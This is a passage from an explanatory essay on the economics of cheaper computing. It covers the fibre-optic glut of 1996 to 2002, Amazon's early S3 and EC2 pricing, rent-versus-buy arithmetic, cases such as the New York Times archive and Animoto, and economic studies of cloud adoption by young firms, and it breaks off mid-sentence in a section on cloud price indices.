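Even the true stories of underestimated demand are weak evidence, because people tell them only when new uses appeared. A list of famous underestimates would look the same whether new uses turned up nine times in ten or one time in ten. To learn how often people find new uses for cheaper computing, we would need a list of every case in which computing became cheap, made before anyone knew the outcome, and no such list exists.

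The failures are easy to find. Texas Instruments cut the price of its home computer from several hundred dollars to around $100 in the early 1980s. Sales rose into the millions, but the company lost hundreds of millions of dollars and left the business in October 1983. Unused capacity leaves even less of a trace, since histories rarely mention PCs that sat switched on and idle. In 1999, SETI@home asked PC owners to lend it their machines' spare time to search for signals from other civilizations. Millions of people signed up, and many had plenty of spare computing time to lend.

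### Fibre-optic cable, 1996 to 2002

The largest case of unused capacity was in the networks that connected the computers. After the United States opened its telephone markets to more competition in 1996, new companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Many justified the spending by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. The figure came from UUNET, a network company owned by WorldCom, and the US Commerce Department repeated it in a 1998 report, *The Emerging Digital Economy*.

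Doubling every hundred days means growing about 12.6-fold a year. In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), AT&T researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko checked the claim against the available traffic data and found that traffic had grown about that fast for a short period in 1995 and 1996, but had otherwise roughly doubled each year. Odlyzko's later estimates show traffic still roughly doubling each year, from around 3,000 terabytes a month on the main US networks at the end of 1997 to around 100,000 at the end of 2002. Over four years, doubling annually multiplies traffic by 16, while doubling every hundred days multiplies it by about 25,000.

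Meanwhile, engineers were increasing the capacity of each strand by sending many colours of light through it at once. The leading system of 1996 carried about 40 gigabits a second, and by 2000 manufacturers were offering 1,600. As with faster chips, the network needs fewer strands if traffic grows 16 times and each strand can carry 40 times as much. Odlyzko's figure for the end of 2002 implies average traffic of about 300 gigabits a second across all the main US networks, less than a fifth of what one strand could carry with the best equipment. Real networks need much more capacity than this average because traffic has peaks and has to reach many cities, but the gap was still very large.

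Press estimates in 2001 and 2002 mostly put the share of long-distance fibre in use at 5% or less. That figure overstates the waste, because most of the cost is in digging the trench, and a company that has dug one might as well lay spare strands. The owners' finances are better evidence of overbuilding. Wholesale prices on the busiest routes fell by roughly 90% in about four years. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt, and a Singaporean company later bought more than 60% of it for $250 million. WorldCom went bankrupt that July, though accounting fraud was also a cause. Total revenue at Corning, the largest maker of optical fibre, fell from about $7 billion in 2000 to about $3 billion in 2002.

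Demand for data kept growing throughout this period. If traffic rose 16-fold while prices fell 90%, and we attribute the whole rise to lower prices, the elasticity was about 1.2 and spending would have risen by about 60%. That was not enough to save the investors, because they had built for traffic hundreds of times larger and needed the revenue to match.

Companies did find uses for the cable. Cheap undersea capacity helped Indian firms sell software and call-centre work to American customers. By 2005 Google was hiring people to negotiate purchases of unlit fibre. YouTube opened to the public that year, and Netflix began streaming films in 2007. Most of the profit from the cheap cable went to these companies and their customers, or to whoever bought the networks out of bankruptcy.

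An owner who borrows $1 billion at 10% to finance a cable and earns nothing for seven years then owes $1.95 billion. A buyer who borrows $100 million on the same terms to purchase the cable out of bankruptcy would owe $195 million. Traffic that arrives in the seventh year can therefore make the second owner rich even if it is too little to repay the first owner's debt.

Fibre laid too early could still be used when demand arrived, because the glass stays usable for decades. Computers became obsolete too quickly for that. At the rate in Nordhaus's series for 1995 to 2006, a buyer in the seventh year would have got about 70 times as much calculation for the same money from a new machine, so late demand would have gone to new hardware rather than to the idle old machines.

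## Servers by the hour, 2006 to 2010

Investors expected traffic from web companies to fill the new cables, and most of those companies ran on servers they had bought. The founder of Beliefnet, a religion website, recalled in Fortune (2016) that the site cost about $1 million to design and build, and that the company kept its servers in a closet it paid to cool. Zagat, the restaurant guide, raised $36 million in 1999 to take its online business from an idea to paying customers. Someone who worked on that business wrote on the blog of the software company Telerik that a firm with uneven traffic usually bought more servers than it needed.

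Other firms rented space for their machines in somebody else's building. Jeff Barr, who later wrote the blog for Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had run projects at such sites. In AWS's *Happy 15th Birthday Amazon EC2*, he complained about their "inflexible long-term commitments" and the difficulty of adding machines when demand rose.

Buying servers also took time. The drug company Eli Lilly needed seven and a half weeks to get a new server running and three months for a cluster of 64, according to *Cloud Computing* (Hilley, 2009), a Georgia Tech report on the first cloud services.

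Starting a web company became much cheaper before anybody could rent a server by the hour. Joe Kraus co-founded Excite, a web portal of the 1990s, and later a software start-up called JotSpot. Excite needed $3 million to get from idea to launch, and JotSpot needed $100,000. *Why it's such a great time to be an entrepreneur* (2005) quotes a post in which Kraus credited the drop to free software, cheaper labour abroad, search advertising and, above all, cheaper hardware. Excite had paid up to $60,000 for a server, while JotSpot paid about $1,000 for an unbranded one. Comparisons between the web companies of 1999 and those of 2010 therefore overstate how much renting servers reduced costs. By 2005 a small firm could afford a few servers, but it still had to guess how many it would need and wait weeks for more if it guessed too low.

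### Amazon's first price list

Amazon started with storage, launching S3 (the Simple Storage Service) in March 2006. It charged 15 cents per gigabyte per month plus 20 cents per gigabyte transferred, with no minimum fee, according to Amazon's *S3 Provides Application Programming Interface for Highly Scalable Reliable, Low-Latency Storage* (2006). The rate was the same for one gigabyte as for a thousand. By August, S3 held more than 800 million files and other objects, according to eWeek's *Amazons Banks Rise with Online Storage Content* (2006).

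That month Amazon added the Elastic Compute Cloud, or EC2, which rented out servers at 10 cents an hour. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Beta* describes each server as equivalent to a machine with a 1.7 GHz Intel processor, 1.75 gigabytes of memory and 160 gigabytes of disk. Renting one for a working day cost less than a dollar, and renting it all year cost $876, about as much as Kraus paid for a server outright.

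The first version offered only one size of machine, in one part of the United States, and an account could run at most 20 machines without a special arrangement. Shutting down a machine erased its disk, so customers had to copy anything they wanted to keep to S3. But they could start with just a credit card, without a salesperson or contract.

Users of Amazon's discussion forum soon described how they wanted to use the hourly servers. One planned to process brain scans, which required 15 to 20 machines for a couple of hours every few weeks. Another pointed out that a company could halve the cost of running its inventory software by switching the server off between 7pm and 7am.

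### Virtual machines, pooling and scale

Amazon could sell small amounts of computing because a program called Xen divided each physical server into several virtual machines. Each one had its own operating system and its own share of the processor, memory and disk, so it looked to the customer like a separate computer.

To rent a virtual machine, a customer chose a disk image, which is a stored copy of an operating system and any programs the customer wanted on it. The customer's software then sent Amazon a request over the internet. Amazon found a physical server with room, copied the image onto it and started the virtual machine, usually within two to five minutes. Amazon charged by the hour until the customer shut the machine down, after which it could give the space to somebody else. It rounded partial hours up, so a ten-minute job cost as much as a sixty-minute one.

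Pooling many customers on the same machines made this profitable. Suppose each of 100 customers uses 10 servers on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and wants enough capacity to cover two standard deviations above its average. If they buy their own servers, each needs 20, so together they buy 2,000 and use half of them on average. If their use varies independently, the standard deviation of their combined use is 5 × √100 = 50. A cloud company can then cover the same two standard deviations with 1,000 + 2 × 50 = 1,100 servers and keep 91% of them busy on average.

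In this example, server purchases fall by 45% unless the customers respond to cheaper computing by using about 80% more of it.

If customers tend to be busy at the same time, with a correlation of 0.2 between every pair, the standard deviation of the total rises from 50 to 228 and the cloud company needs 1,456 servers. Shops, for example, all peak on the Friday after Thanksgiving. On that day in 2008, the websites of Amazon and Target, a large retailer that ran its site on AWS, both slowed by about 50%, according to *Above the Clouds* (Armbrust, Fox and colleagues, 2009), the longer original version of the Berkeley paper *A View of Cloud Computing*. Other retailers had worse trouble that day, so pooling may still have helped.

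Size gave the cloud companies a second advantage. The Berkeley researchers reproduce estimates for 2006 by James Hamilton, a data-centre engineer:

| | Data centre with about 1,000 servers | Data centre with about 50,000 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Network, per megabit per second per month | $95 | $13 |
| Storage, per gigabyte per month | $2.20 | $0.40 |
| Servers per administrator | about 140 | more than 1,000 |

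These costs differ by a factor of five to seven. Other estimates put the advantage at three to five. The table omits servers, on which the discount was probably smaller because small buyers could also get cheap generic machines. A large operator could also build where electricity was cheap. Electricity cost 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in Idaho and 10 cents in California, and sending data over fibre costs less than sending power over transmission lines.

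A very large data centre cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and few companies would have built one just to find out whether anyone wanted to rent it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were already building them for their own websites.

### Three new features, and Intel's attempt

From the point of view of somebody buying hardware, Armbrust and colleagues considered three things about these services new:

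1. The supply of computing appeared to be unlimited and arrived on demand, so customers did not have to plan far ahead.
2. Customers made no up-front commitment, so they could start small and add machines only when they needed them.
3. Customers paid for short periods, such as a processor by the hour or storage by the day, and could stop paying by giving the capacity back.

Not everyone thought this was new. Larry Ellison, who ran the software company Oracle, complained in 2008 that the industry had redefined cloud computing to include "everything that we already do".

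The Berkeley researchers argued that earlier attempts to sell computing as a utility failed because each lacked one or two of the three features. Their example is Intel Computing Services, which in 2000 and 2001 required customers to negotiate a contract and commit for much longer than an hour. Intel called the business Intel Online Services in its announcements. In April 2000 it opened a data centre in Virginia with room for 10,000 servers. Intel (2000) said the centre would cost up to $130 million when fully equipped. Two years later, Intel (2002) announced that it was closing the business and taking a charge of about $100 million.

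The contracts may have contributed, but the timing suggests that the dot-com crash did too. Intel blamed market trends and the financial outlook for the whole hosting industry, which had just lost many of its customers in the crash. If Intel had rented by the hour, its customers could have left even sooner.

Time-sharing doesn't fit the argument neatly either. It grew for two decades without an apparently unlimited supply, and it declined because small computers became cheap. EC2 itself lacked the first feature when it opened, since 20 machines is far from an unlimited supply. The three features describe well what customers liked about the new services, but very few cases support them as an explanation of why the earlier ones failed.

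### The rent-or-buy formula

Armbrust and colleagues also gave a rule for choosing between renting and owning. Renting is the better choice when

UserHours(cloud) × (revenue − cost(cloud)) ≥ UserHours(data centre) × (revenue − cost(data centre) ÷ utilization)

Each side is the profit from one option. UserHours is the total time people spend using the service, and revenue is what the company earns from each of those hours, for instance from advertising. Cost(cloud) is the rent for the computing that one user-hour takes. Cost(data centre) is what the same computing would cost on the company's own machines if they were always busy. Dividing by utilization adds the cost of idle time, which is why the online shop that used a third of its capacity paid 30 cents for each useful hour of a 10-cent server.

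If people would use the service equally either way, the user-hours and the revenue cancel out, and what remains is

cost(cloud) ≤ cost(data centre) ÷ utilization

Renting then wins as long as its price is no more than 1 ÷ utilization times the owner's cost.

The paper applies this to a service that needs 500 servers at noon, 100 at midnight and 300 on average. The service uses 300 × 24 = 7,200 server-hours a day, but an owner has to buy enough servers for the peak and so pays for 500 × 24 = 12,000. Utilization is 60%, and the owner pays for 12,000 ÷ 7,200 = 1.67 times the server-hours used, which the paper rounds to 1.7. Owning is cheaper once a rented server-hour costs more than 1.67 times as much as an owned one. If an owned server costs 6 cents an hour, the break-even rent is 10 cents.

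This calculation slightly favours owning, because it assumes the owner can run all 500 servers at full load at noon. Response times grow very long as a server approaches full load, and the paper puts the usable share of a data centre's capacity at 60% to 80%. At 80%, the owner needs 625 servers and the break-even premium rises to 2.1. The cloud company also needs spare servers, but its price already includes their cost.

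Many companies used their servers far less than this. The paper cites estimates of 5% to 20% for average utilization in data centres, which would make renting worthwhile at 5 to 20 times the cost of owning. An Amazon vice president put utilization at 10% to 15%, though Amazon had an interest in a low number.

Renting can also be more profitable than owning when it lets a company serve more user-hours. Suppose a site earns 10 cents per user-hour and can rent computing for 3 cents or own it for 1 cent, which is effectively 2 cents at 50% utilization. The rent is three times the cost of owning, above the break-even of two, so owning is more profitable per user-hour. But if people want a million user-hours and the company has bought only enough servers to supply 800,000, owning yields a profit of 800,000 × 8 cents = $64,000, while renting yields 1,000,000 × 7 cents = $70,000.

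Users who find a site slow may also never return. Armbrust and colleagues mention Friendster, an early social network whose pages could take 40 seconds to load. Many people believe this is partly why it lost its users to MySpace and Facebook.

### One hundred servers for a day

An EC2 bill is the hourly price times the number of servers times the number of hours, so a customer whose work splits into independent pieces can rent more servers and finish sooner for the same money. The Berkeley paper calls this "cost associativity", after the rule that regrouping the numbers in a multiplication does not change the result.

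The best-known early case comes from the New York Times. Derek Gottfrid, a programmer there, wanted to try out a large number of rented servers because they were cheap and nobody would notice the bill. Gottfrid (2009) calls the idea a "solution looking for a problem" in *Cheap Parlor Tricks, Counting, and Clustering*. He found a problem in the newspaper's archive. The Times planned to make its old articles free, which would bring more readers, but its software built an article's PDF each time a reader requested it. Making all 11 million PDFs in advance would avoid that work.

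Gottfrid copied 4 terabytes of scanned pages from 1851 to 1922 to S3 and started 100 servers. Hadoop, a free program that divides a large job among many machines, gave each server a share of the articles. Each article's PDF could be made independently, so the servers hardly had to communicate. They finished in about 24 hours and wrote 1.5 terabytes of PDFs back to S3. Gottfrid then found an error in the files and ran the whole job again.

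One run took 2,400 server-hours, which cost $240 at Amazon's list price. Hilley adds $650 for storage and data transfer, for a total of $890. *Hadoop + EC2 + S3 = Super alternatives for researchers* (2008), a blog post, noted that Gottfrid had not published the cost, so the total is an outside estimate. Gottfrid had considered using four of the Times's own servers, which Hilley calculates would have taken nearly a month. The newspaper later used EC2 again to convert 405,000 page images for TimesMachine, which lets readers browse the old issues.

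In March 2008, the US government released 17,481 scanned pages of Hillary Clinton's schedules as First Lady. The engineer Peter Harkins used 200 servers to turn them into searchable text for The Washington Post, which had them online within nine hours. The job took 1,407 server-hours and cost $144.62.

Both jobs are the kind of unplanned use that cheaper computing is supposed to create, and the Times job might never have happened if Gottfrid had needed approval to buy hardware. But both used very little hardware. If a hundred companies a year each ran a job the size of the Times's, spread evenly over the year, the jobs would keep 27 rented machines busy.

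### Animoto's week

Animoto, a start-up founded in 2006, turned customers' photographs into music videos. Brad Jefferson, its co-founder and chief executive, gave Amazon the example of 1,000 people requesting a video at the same moment. If each video took five minutes to make, a single server would need almost three and a half days to finish them all. The founders could have borrowed tens of thousands of dollars for more servers, but they would have been left with the debt if no customers came. Instead, they delayed their launch by several months and rebuilt the product to run on EC2.

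In the spring of 2008 Animoto released a version for Facebook, and about 25,000 people signed up in the first month. Many of them never made a video. One Monday in April, the company began making a first video for each new user automatically. Membership reached 50,000 on Tuesday and 250,000 on Thursday.

Animoto had been using 50 to 100 servers. Barr's blog post *Animoto*, from the same week, reports a peak of about 400 on Tuesday, 900 on Wednesday and 3,400 by Friday morning. At 10 cents each, 3,400 servers cost $340 an hour. A company that bought its own servers could not have kept up, because delivery and installation took weeks.

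Accounts of Animoto's growth differ slightly. Armbrust and colleagues describe a rise from 50 servers to 3,500 in three days, which means doubling every 12 hours, while Barr's figures from Tuesday to Friday imply doubling about once a day. Slides by Clifton, Animoto's technology chief, start from 30 servers, and InformationWeek's *Behind The Music* gives a rise from 40 to 4,000. In all four accounts, the company went from fewer than 100 servers to more than 3,000 within days.

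Demand then fell well below the peak, and Animoto gave the servers back. If Animoto had owned them, it would have had to keep them or sell them at a loss. In the Berkeley paper's example, a company that writes off a $2,100 server over three years and retires it after one year wastes $1,400. Animoto's use of computing rose more than thirtyfold without anybody having to buy a server for it, because Amazon supplied it from machines it already had and could rent to other customers the next week.

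Amazon has told this story many times, while start-ups that rented two servers and then closed go unmentioned. Renting helped those companies too, since they had no hardware left to pay for, but it would take studies of many firms to show whether it helped start-ups in general. Adoption was also still limited. The number of developers registered with AWS rose from 160,000 in early 2006 to 400,000 in mid-2008, according to Vosshall (2008), an Amazon presentation, but registered developers were not necessarily paying customers. In April 2009 Hilley found that, apart from some start-ups and independent projects, use was not yet significant. Most established businesses were only running tests.

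### When owning was cheaper

Renting is least attractive for a steady, predictable load. A company that keeps its servers 80% busy all year should pay a premium of at most 25% to rent, because 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. Many real workloads were much less steady, so whether renting was worthwhile depended on the size of the premium.

The Berkeley paper understates the premium for renting because of an error in its comparison. It estimates that 128 hours of processor time in 2008 cost $1 for the server alone, or $2 including power, cooling and the building. It puts the cost of renting the same amount from Amazon at $2.56, but the calculation printed beside that figure, 128 hours × 2 virtual machines × 10 cents, comes to $25.60. That makes renting about 13 times as expensive as owning, instead of 1.3 times.

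The true ratio depended on whether memory or calculation limited a program. The server in the paper's comparison cost $1,000 and had eight processor cores and 4 gigabytes of memory. Over three years it cost 3.8 cents an hour, or 7.6 cents with power, cooling and the building. Its memory was enough for two of Amazon's small machines, which together rented for 20 cents an hour, or 2.6 times the server's full hourly cost. Going by the specifications in Datamation, its processors could do the work of about 15 small machines, which rented for $1.50 an hour, or about 20 times the server's cost. A program limited by memory was therefore cheaper to run on an owned server at any utilization above 38%, and a program limited by calculation at anything above 5%. These figures leave out staff and networking, and elsewhere the paper prices a server at $2,100, which would cut both ratios by about half.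 Even so, companies with steady, calculation-heavy work had good reason to buy servers.

By the same arithmetic, a single eight-core server could have converted the Times archive in about a week if the program had kept every core busy.

Storage is an even steadier load, because data is rarely deleted. The paper compares $6 to buy enough disk for three copies of 10 gigabytes with $1.20 to $1.50 to keep the same data on S3. But the S3 fee is charged every month, so it exceeds the price of the disk after four or five months. Yet SmugMug, a photo-sharing company, said S3 saved it $500,000 of planned spending on disks in 2006. It had probably been buying storage systems that cost much more than bare disks, and it also saved on power, space and staff.

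Slow uploads could cancel the advantage of fast processing. The Berkeley paper gives the example of a biology lab that produces 500 gigabytes per experiment and needs 1,000 server-hours to analyze it. The lab's own 20 machines would take 50 hours. On EC2, 1,000 servers would finish in one hour for $100, plus $50 for data transfer, but uploading the data at 20 megabits per second would take more than 55 hours. The lab is better off using its own machines unless it sends Amazon a disk by courier, which would get the whole job done in about 20 hours for about $200. At the same upload speed, the Times would have needed 18 days to send its 4 terabytes.

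Some programs also ran badly on rented machines. Scientific simulations whose parts constantly exchange results need very fast connections between servers, which EC2 lacked at first. Training large AI models later required similarly fast connections. Customers depended on one supplier's reliability. S3 failed for about two hours in February 2008 and for six to eight hours that July, though the Berkeley researchers thought few companies' own systems did better.

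A company could own some of its servers and rent the rest when it needed them. Suppose an owned server costs 10 cents an hour and a rented one 15 cents, and the load rises steadily from 100 servers at midnight to 500 at noon and falls back again. Owning a server is cheaper if the company needs it for more than two thirds of the day (10 ÷ 15 = 0.67), which is true of the first 233 servers.

| Daily plan | Cost per day |
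|---|---|
| Own 500 servers | $1,200 |
| Rent everything | $1,080 |
| Own 100, rent the rest | $960 |
| Own 233, rent the rest | $880 |

Armbrust and colleagues call this "surge computing". It leaves the cloud company with the hours that server owners don't want to cover themselves, which are the hardest to fill. Amazon responded by adding other ways to pay. Customers could get a lower hourly rate by paying a fee in advance for a one-year or three-year term. From December 2009 they could also bid for unused machines on what Amazon called the spot market. Liu, who worked on adapting large batch jobs to it, explains that the spot price was much lower, but Amazon could shut a machine down whenever the market price rose above the customer's bid. The spot market therefore suited work that could wait until other customers needed fewer machines.

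## New and small firms on the cloud, 2006 to 2020

In the 2010s economists began to publish studies of whether renting computing helped new firms in general, not just successes like Animoto. Most find that young or small firms gained from it, but they differ enormously on how much.

### Which firms rented

Small firms had the most reason to switch to the cloud, because a firm that owns its servers has to buy at least one, even if its work fills only a small part of it. A firm that needed a server for one hour a day would have paid $36.50 a year at Amazon's first price, while a server of its own would have cost around $1,000 and sat idle 96% of the time.

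In the United States, small and young firms seem to have adopted the cloud more readily than large, old ones. Nicholas Bloom and Nicolas Pierri, economists at Stanford, tracked cloud use at more than a million firms. According to *Cloudy with a chance of disruption*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, the share of firms using the cloud rose from 0.3% in 2010 to 7% in 2016. The article describes this as more than doubling every year, but the two figures imply growth of about 69% a year. Between 10% and 15% of firms with fewer than 25 employees used the cloud, compared with 5% to 10% of firms with 500 or more, and firms with about 100 employees used it least. Young firms also adopted it faster than old ones. Personal computers and e-commerce had spread in the opposite order, from large, old firms to small, young ones.

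These figures are not fully consistent. Most American firms have fewer than 25 employees, so the overall rate of 7% should not be lower than the rate for small firms. The sample may contain too many mid-sized firms, or the comparison by size may cover a different year.

European surveys show the opposite pattern. In British data for 2008, 2013 and 2015, an average of 17% of young firms and 24% of older ones used the cloud. In France, firms that used it in 2015 had average sales of €343 million, four times the average for firms that didn't. Both surveys leave out firms with fewer than ten employees, which may explain part of the disagreement.

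Adoption alone doesn't show that anything new happened. Pierri said that he and Bloom had no data on whether the cloud helped firms grow or survive.

### Cheaper trials for investors

Venture capitalists buy shares in start-ups and expect most of them to fail. *Entrepreneurship and the Cost of Experimentation* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) models each start-up as two investments. The first pays for a trial, which reveals something about the start-up's prospects, and the second pays for everything after that.

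Suppose a trial costs $1 million, one start-up in ten passes it, and a start-up that passes needs another $4 million and is then worth $12 million. An investor who backs ten start-ups spends $10 million on trials and $4 million on the one that passes, and loses $2 million. If rented servers cut the cost of a trial to $200,000, the investor spends $6 million in total and makes a $6 million profit. The profit depends on dropping the nine failures, because funding all ten in full would cost $42 million.

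Founders dislike being dropped, so some investors promise to stay in return for a larger share of the company. In the model, cheaper trials make that promise less attractive. Investors who quickly stop funding failing companies begin to back founders nobody would have funded before, while the committed investors keep the safer projects. Ewens and colleagues think this explains why people complained that venture capitalists had become timid in the same years that other investors were backing startups that were unlikely to succeed.

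To test the model, they compared investments made in 2001–05 with those made in 2006–10, after Amazon launched EC2, and checked whether investors changed their behaviour more in industries where EC2 made it cheaper to start a company. In those industries, investors put less money into each new start-up, chose younger founders who were less likely to have started a company before, and were much less likely to invest a second time. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018), the final version of the paper, describes a "spray and pray" approach, in which investors give many start-ups a little money and little supervision.

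This is the most direct evidence that cheaper computing led to companies that would not otherwise have existed. But it is hard to credit EC2 alone because of the timing. The earlier period followed the dot-com crash, when investors avoided web companies. In the later period, the first iPhones came out and Facebook opened to outside software, which helped many of the same industries. Free software and cheap servers had also cut the cost of starting a web company before 2006, as the founder of Excite and JotSpot found.

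The 2018 paper also finds that complex technologies, whose early trials cost more and reveal less, received a smaller share of the new activity. Investors may therefore have funded some web start-ups instead of other kinds of company.

### Survival and growth

Renting could also help existing firms by making their mistakes cheaper. Jin and McElheran (2025), in *Economies Before Scale*, studied this with confidential US Census Bureau records on more than 26,000 factories a year from 2006 to 2014. The records separate what each factory spent on its own computers from what it spent on outside computer services, a category that includes the cloud. About 41,000 of the 240,000 annual records come from factories in their first five years.

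Among young plants, 1% more spending on outside services was associated with 0.007% more sales, holding other inputs constant. Older plants showed no gain. The average young plant had sales of $30 million and spent about $20,000 on these services, so doubling that spending would be associated with roughly $145,000 in extra sales. That return is too large to credit to the services alone, since plants that spent more probably differed in other ways, such as having better managers.

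Jin and McElheran tried several statistical corrections for this, and most gave effects between 0.007% and 0.031%. One correction, based on how common data-service companies were in the plant's county, gave 0.4%. That would mean doubling a $20,000 bill raises a plant's sales by about a third, so I would disregard that estimate.

The results for survival are easier to believe. About 15% of young plants closed each year. Plants that spent 2.7 times as much on outside services were 4.9% less likely to close, which would lower the closure rate to about 14%, though this result is weakly significant. Young plants with 2.7 times as much computer equipment of their own were 4.6% more likely to close.

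The benefit seems to come from flexibility, since a plant that misjudges its market can cancel a service but can't recover what it paid for a server. Outside services helped young plants most in industries with unpredictable demand, where they also helped older plants. Young plants that were probably short of money gained no more than other young plants, which is hard to explain if the main attraction was a lower price.

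It is uncertain how much of this is due to the cloud. Jin and McElheran emphasized cloud computing in particular in a 2018 draft, but the published paper is more cautious because the records don't list cloud spending separately. It still finds that the gains for young plants appeared only after 2009, around the time cloud services became suitable for ordinary companies. Most of the young plants were not start-ups, since 70% belonged to firms with several sites.

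*Cloud Computing and Firm Growth* (DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis, 2025) looked directly at cloud use in 8,251 British firms. Successful firms may be more likely to choose the cloud, so the study used the spread of fibre broadband to isolate the cloud's effect. Cloud services need fast uploads, which older broadband didn't provide. Between 2009 and 2014, engineers fitted fibre equipment in about 30% of Britain's telephone exchanges. The last stretch of the line was still copper, so a firm 200 metres from the equipment could get 80 megabits a second, while a firm 2 kilometres away got 17. Firms could hardly have chosen their location to get fibre, because some exchange sites date from the nineteenth century and the study left out firms founded after 2008, when the fibre plans became public.

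Firms on an upgraded exchange were about 10 percentage points more likely to use the cloud, and each kilometre from the exchange reduced this by about 3 points. DeStefano and colleagues then compared the growth of firms that fibre had made more likely to use the cloud with that of other firms. Among firms that were ten years old or younger in 2008, using the cloud raised employment by 14.3% a year and sales by 15.9% a year. Over seven years, that gives a young firm about 2.6 times as many employees as it would otherwise have had, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 4.7 times. Older firms didn't grow, and they closed some of their sites.

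By the study's rough calculation, the cloud added about 4 percentage points to UK employment between 2008 and 2015. That calculation doesn't subtract the workers and customers that growing firms took from other firms. The study also left out firms founded after 2008, so it can't show whether the cloud caused anyone to start a company.

### Did growing firms choose the cloud?

In Britain, a simple comparison gives young cloud users 1.4 times as many employees as non-users, while the fibre method gives 2.6 times. This is surprising because, if fast-growing firms tend to choose the cloud, the simple comparison exaggerates its effect and correcting for that should lower the estimate. DeStefano and colleagues suggest that the estimate rose because fibre mainly persuaded the firms with the most to gain. That is possible, but the same method implies that the cloud raised sales per worker at older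 firms by 89% over seven years, which is hard to believe, and a 2019 draft of their paper found no productivity gain at those firms. Fibre may also have helped firms in ways unrelated to the cloud, although DeStefano and colleagues checked several other technologies and found little sign of this.

In France the correction lowered the estimated effect of cloud use, as expected. *Scaling up to the cloud* (Caldarola and Fontanelli, 2024) matched surveys of cloud use in 2015, 2017 and 2019 to firms' accounts. For the correction it used lightning instead of fibre, since lightning damages internet equipment and slows the spread of good connections. Cloud users' sales grew about 9% more over five years than those of otherwise similar firms, and about 6% more after the correction. Lightning is a weak predictor, though, since doubling the number of strikes reduces a firm's chance of having a very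 fast connection by less than half a percentage point.

The closest British equivalent, an estimate for firms of all ages, is a 56% gain in sales over seven years. The two studies use different methods and samples, but a gap that large suggests that at least one of the corrections is wrong. The size of the French result seems more plausible for a change in how firms buy computing.

The French gains were larger for small firms. For each tenfold increase in a firm's initial sales, the extra growth over five years was about 4 percentage points lower. Firm age made no significant difference, whereas Jin and McElheran found that age mattered more than size.

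Caldarola and Fontanelli also looked separately at each type of cloud service that firms bought. Firms that rented storage or software grew faster, and only software helped small firms more than large ones. Firms that rented computing power grew no faster than the rest. The share of all surveyed French firms that rented computing power rose from about 5% in 2015 to 12% in 2019, so demand grew without a measurable effect on sales. Caldarola and Fontanelli suggest that uses such as AI may need years of other investment before they pay off.

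### New uses and old ones

Some of the work done on rented servers had moved there from owned ones. Older British firms that adopted the cloud cut their own IT investment per employee by about 48%, while young firms showed no significant change. In the factories Jin and McElheran studied, the share of the IT budget spent on outside services rose by about 3 percentage points after 2007, and the share spent on owned computer equipment fell by about 5.

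The cloud-era products that people cite most often combine new work with work that firms had already run on their own machines. Netflix began moving to Amazon's servers in August 2008, after a database failure stopped it from shipping DVDs for three days, and finished in early 2016. By Netflix's account, people streamed about a thousand times as much video when the move ended as in 2008. Streaming was new, but customer records and billing had previously run on Netflix's own machines. Since 2012 Netflix has also delivered video from servers it designed and placed inside internet providers' networks, so it kept buying hardware for the steadiest part of the load.

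Instagram, the photo-sharing service, had no old systems to move. It opened in October 2010 on a single server, which could not keep up, and switched to Amazon within days. Renting suited a company that couldn't predict its own popularity, though its growth also depended on millions of people owning phones with good cameras. In December 2011, when it had more than 10 million users, its engineers wrote that they were running more than 100 virtual machines, or roughly one for every 100,000 users. Four months later, Facebook agreed to buy the company, which had 13 employees, for $1 billion. Even a very successful new product could therefore add little to the demand for servers.

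Dropbox, the file storage company, began by storing its users' files on Amazon's S3. By October 2015 it had moved more than 90% of its users' data to machines it owned, and it told investors in 2018 that the move had reduced its costs by about $75 million over two years. Storage is a steady load, so by the rent-or-buy formula, owning the machines is cheaper once a company is large enough to run them well.

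Less famous firms found new uses too. SIEPR mentions a small company that stores data on the movements of dairy cows to track their pregnancies and milk production. How much computing the company uses is unknown, as it is for nearly all the firms in these studies.

### Large firms and concentration

Several studies that Caldarola and Fontanelli review suggest that large firms benefit most from information technology (IT) in general. James Bessen found that the largest firms grew faster in industries that use IT intensively, and linked this to software that firms develop for themselves and don't share. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that IT increased the size of large firms more than that of small ones, because a large firm can copy a good process to many sites. Danial Lashkari and colleagues found that larger French firms spend a higher share of their sales on IT.

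The cloud could work differently, because it removes some of the fixed cost that only a large firm can spread over many sales. Caldarola and Fontanelli checked this in French industries with a concentration index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, which rises when a few firms dominate. Doubling the share of firms that used the cloud was associated with an index about 3% lower, while doubling the number of IT employees was associated with one about 20% higher.

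These are correlations across 174 observations, and the authors don't expect the cloud to reverse the trend towards concentration. Renting servers may even increase concentration in some markets, because a start-up that can grow from one server to thousands in a week can take over a market before its rivals react. Industry averages would not show this.

### Learning to use rented machines

A firm can rent a server with a credit card, but using many servers well takes skill. *Technology Support and Post-Adoption IT Service Use* (2017), a study of cloud customers, notes that any rented server may disappear without warning, so programmers have to design software that keeps running when one does. The software also has to spread its work over many machines, or extra servers won't help. Programs written for a single office computer usually aren't designed to do either.

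Mistakes can also cost more on the cloud. *Cloud Computing: Co-Invention for the Masses* (Technology Policy Institute, 2018) describes a programmer whose searches of a large dataset on Google's cloud cost more than $4,000. Careful searches of a sample would have cost a few dollars. On a computer the programmer already owned, the same mistake would only have wasted time.

Using processor records from nearly 100,000 firms, *Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies* finds that firms used the cloud 33% more productively after a year and kept improving for about four years. A firm that gets 33% more work out of each rented machine needs 25% fewer machines for the same work, so a new customer will later need less hardware than it first rents, unless it finds more work to do.

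## Cloud prices, use and server purchases, 2009 to 2022

Firms moved to the cloud while its prices were falling. Amazon often kept the hourly rate the same but provided a better machine for it, so measuring how fast prices fell requires adjusting its listed prices for quality.

### How far prices fell

Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2021), in *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, collected the prices that Amazon posted each quarter from 2009 to 2016 for rented servers, rented databases (a server plus the software to run a database on it) and storage. They used old web pages from the Internet Archive, and had 4,079 server prices covering 55 configurations.

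For servers and databases, they took each pair of neighbouring quarters and fitted the equation

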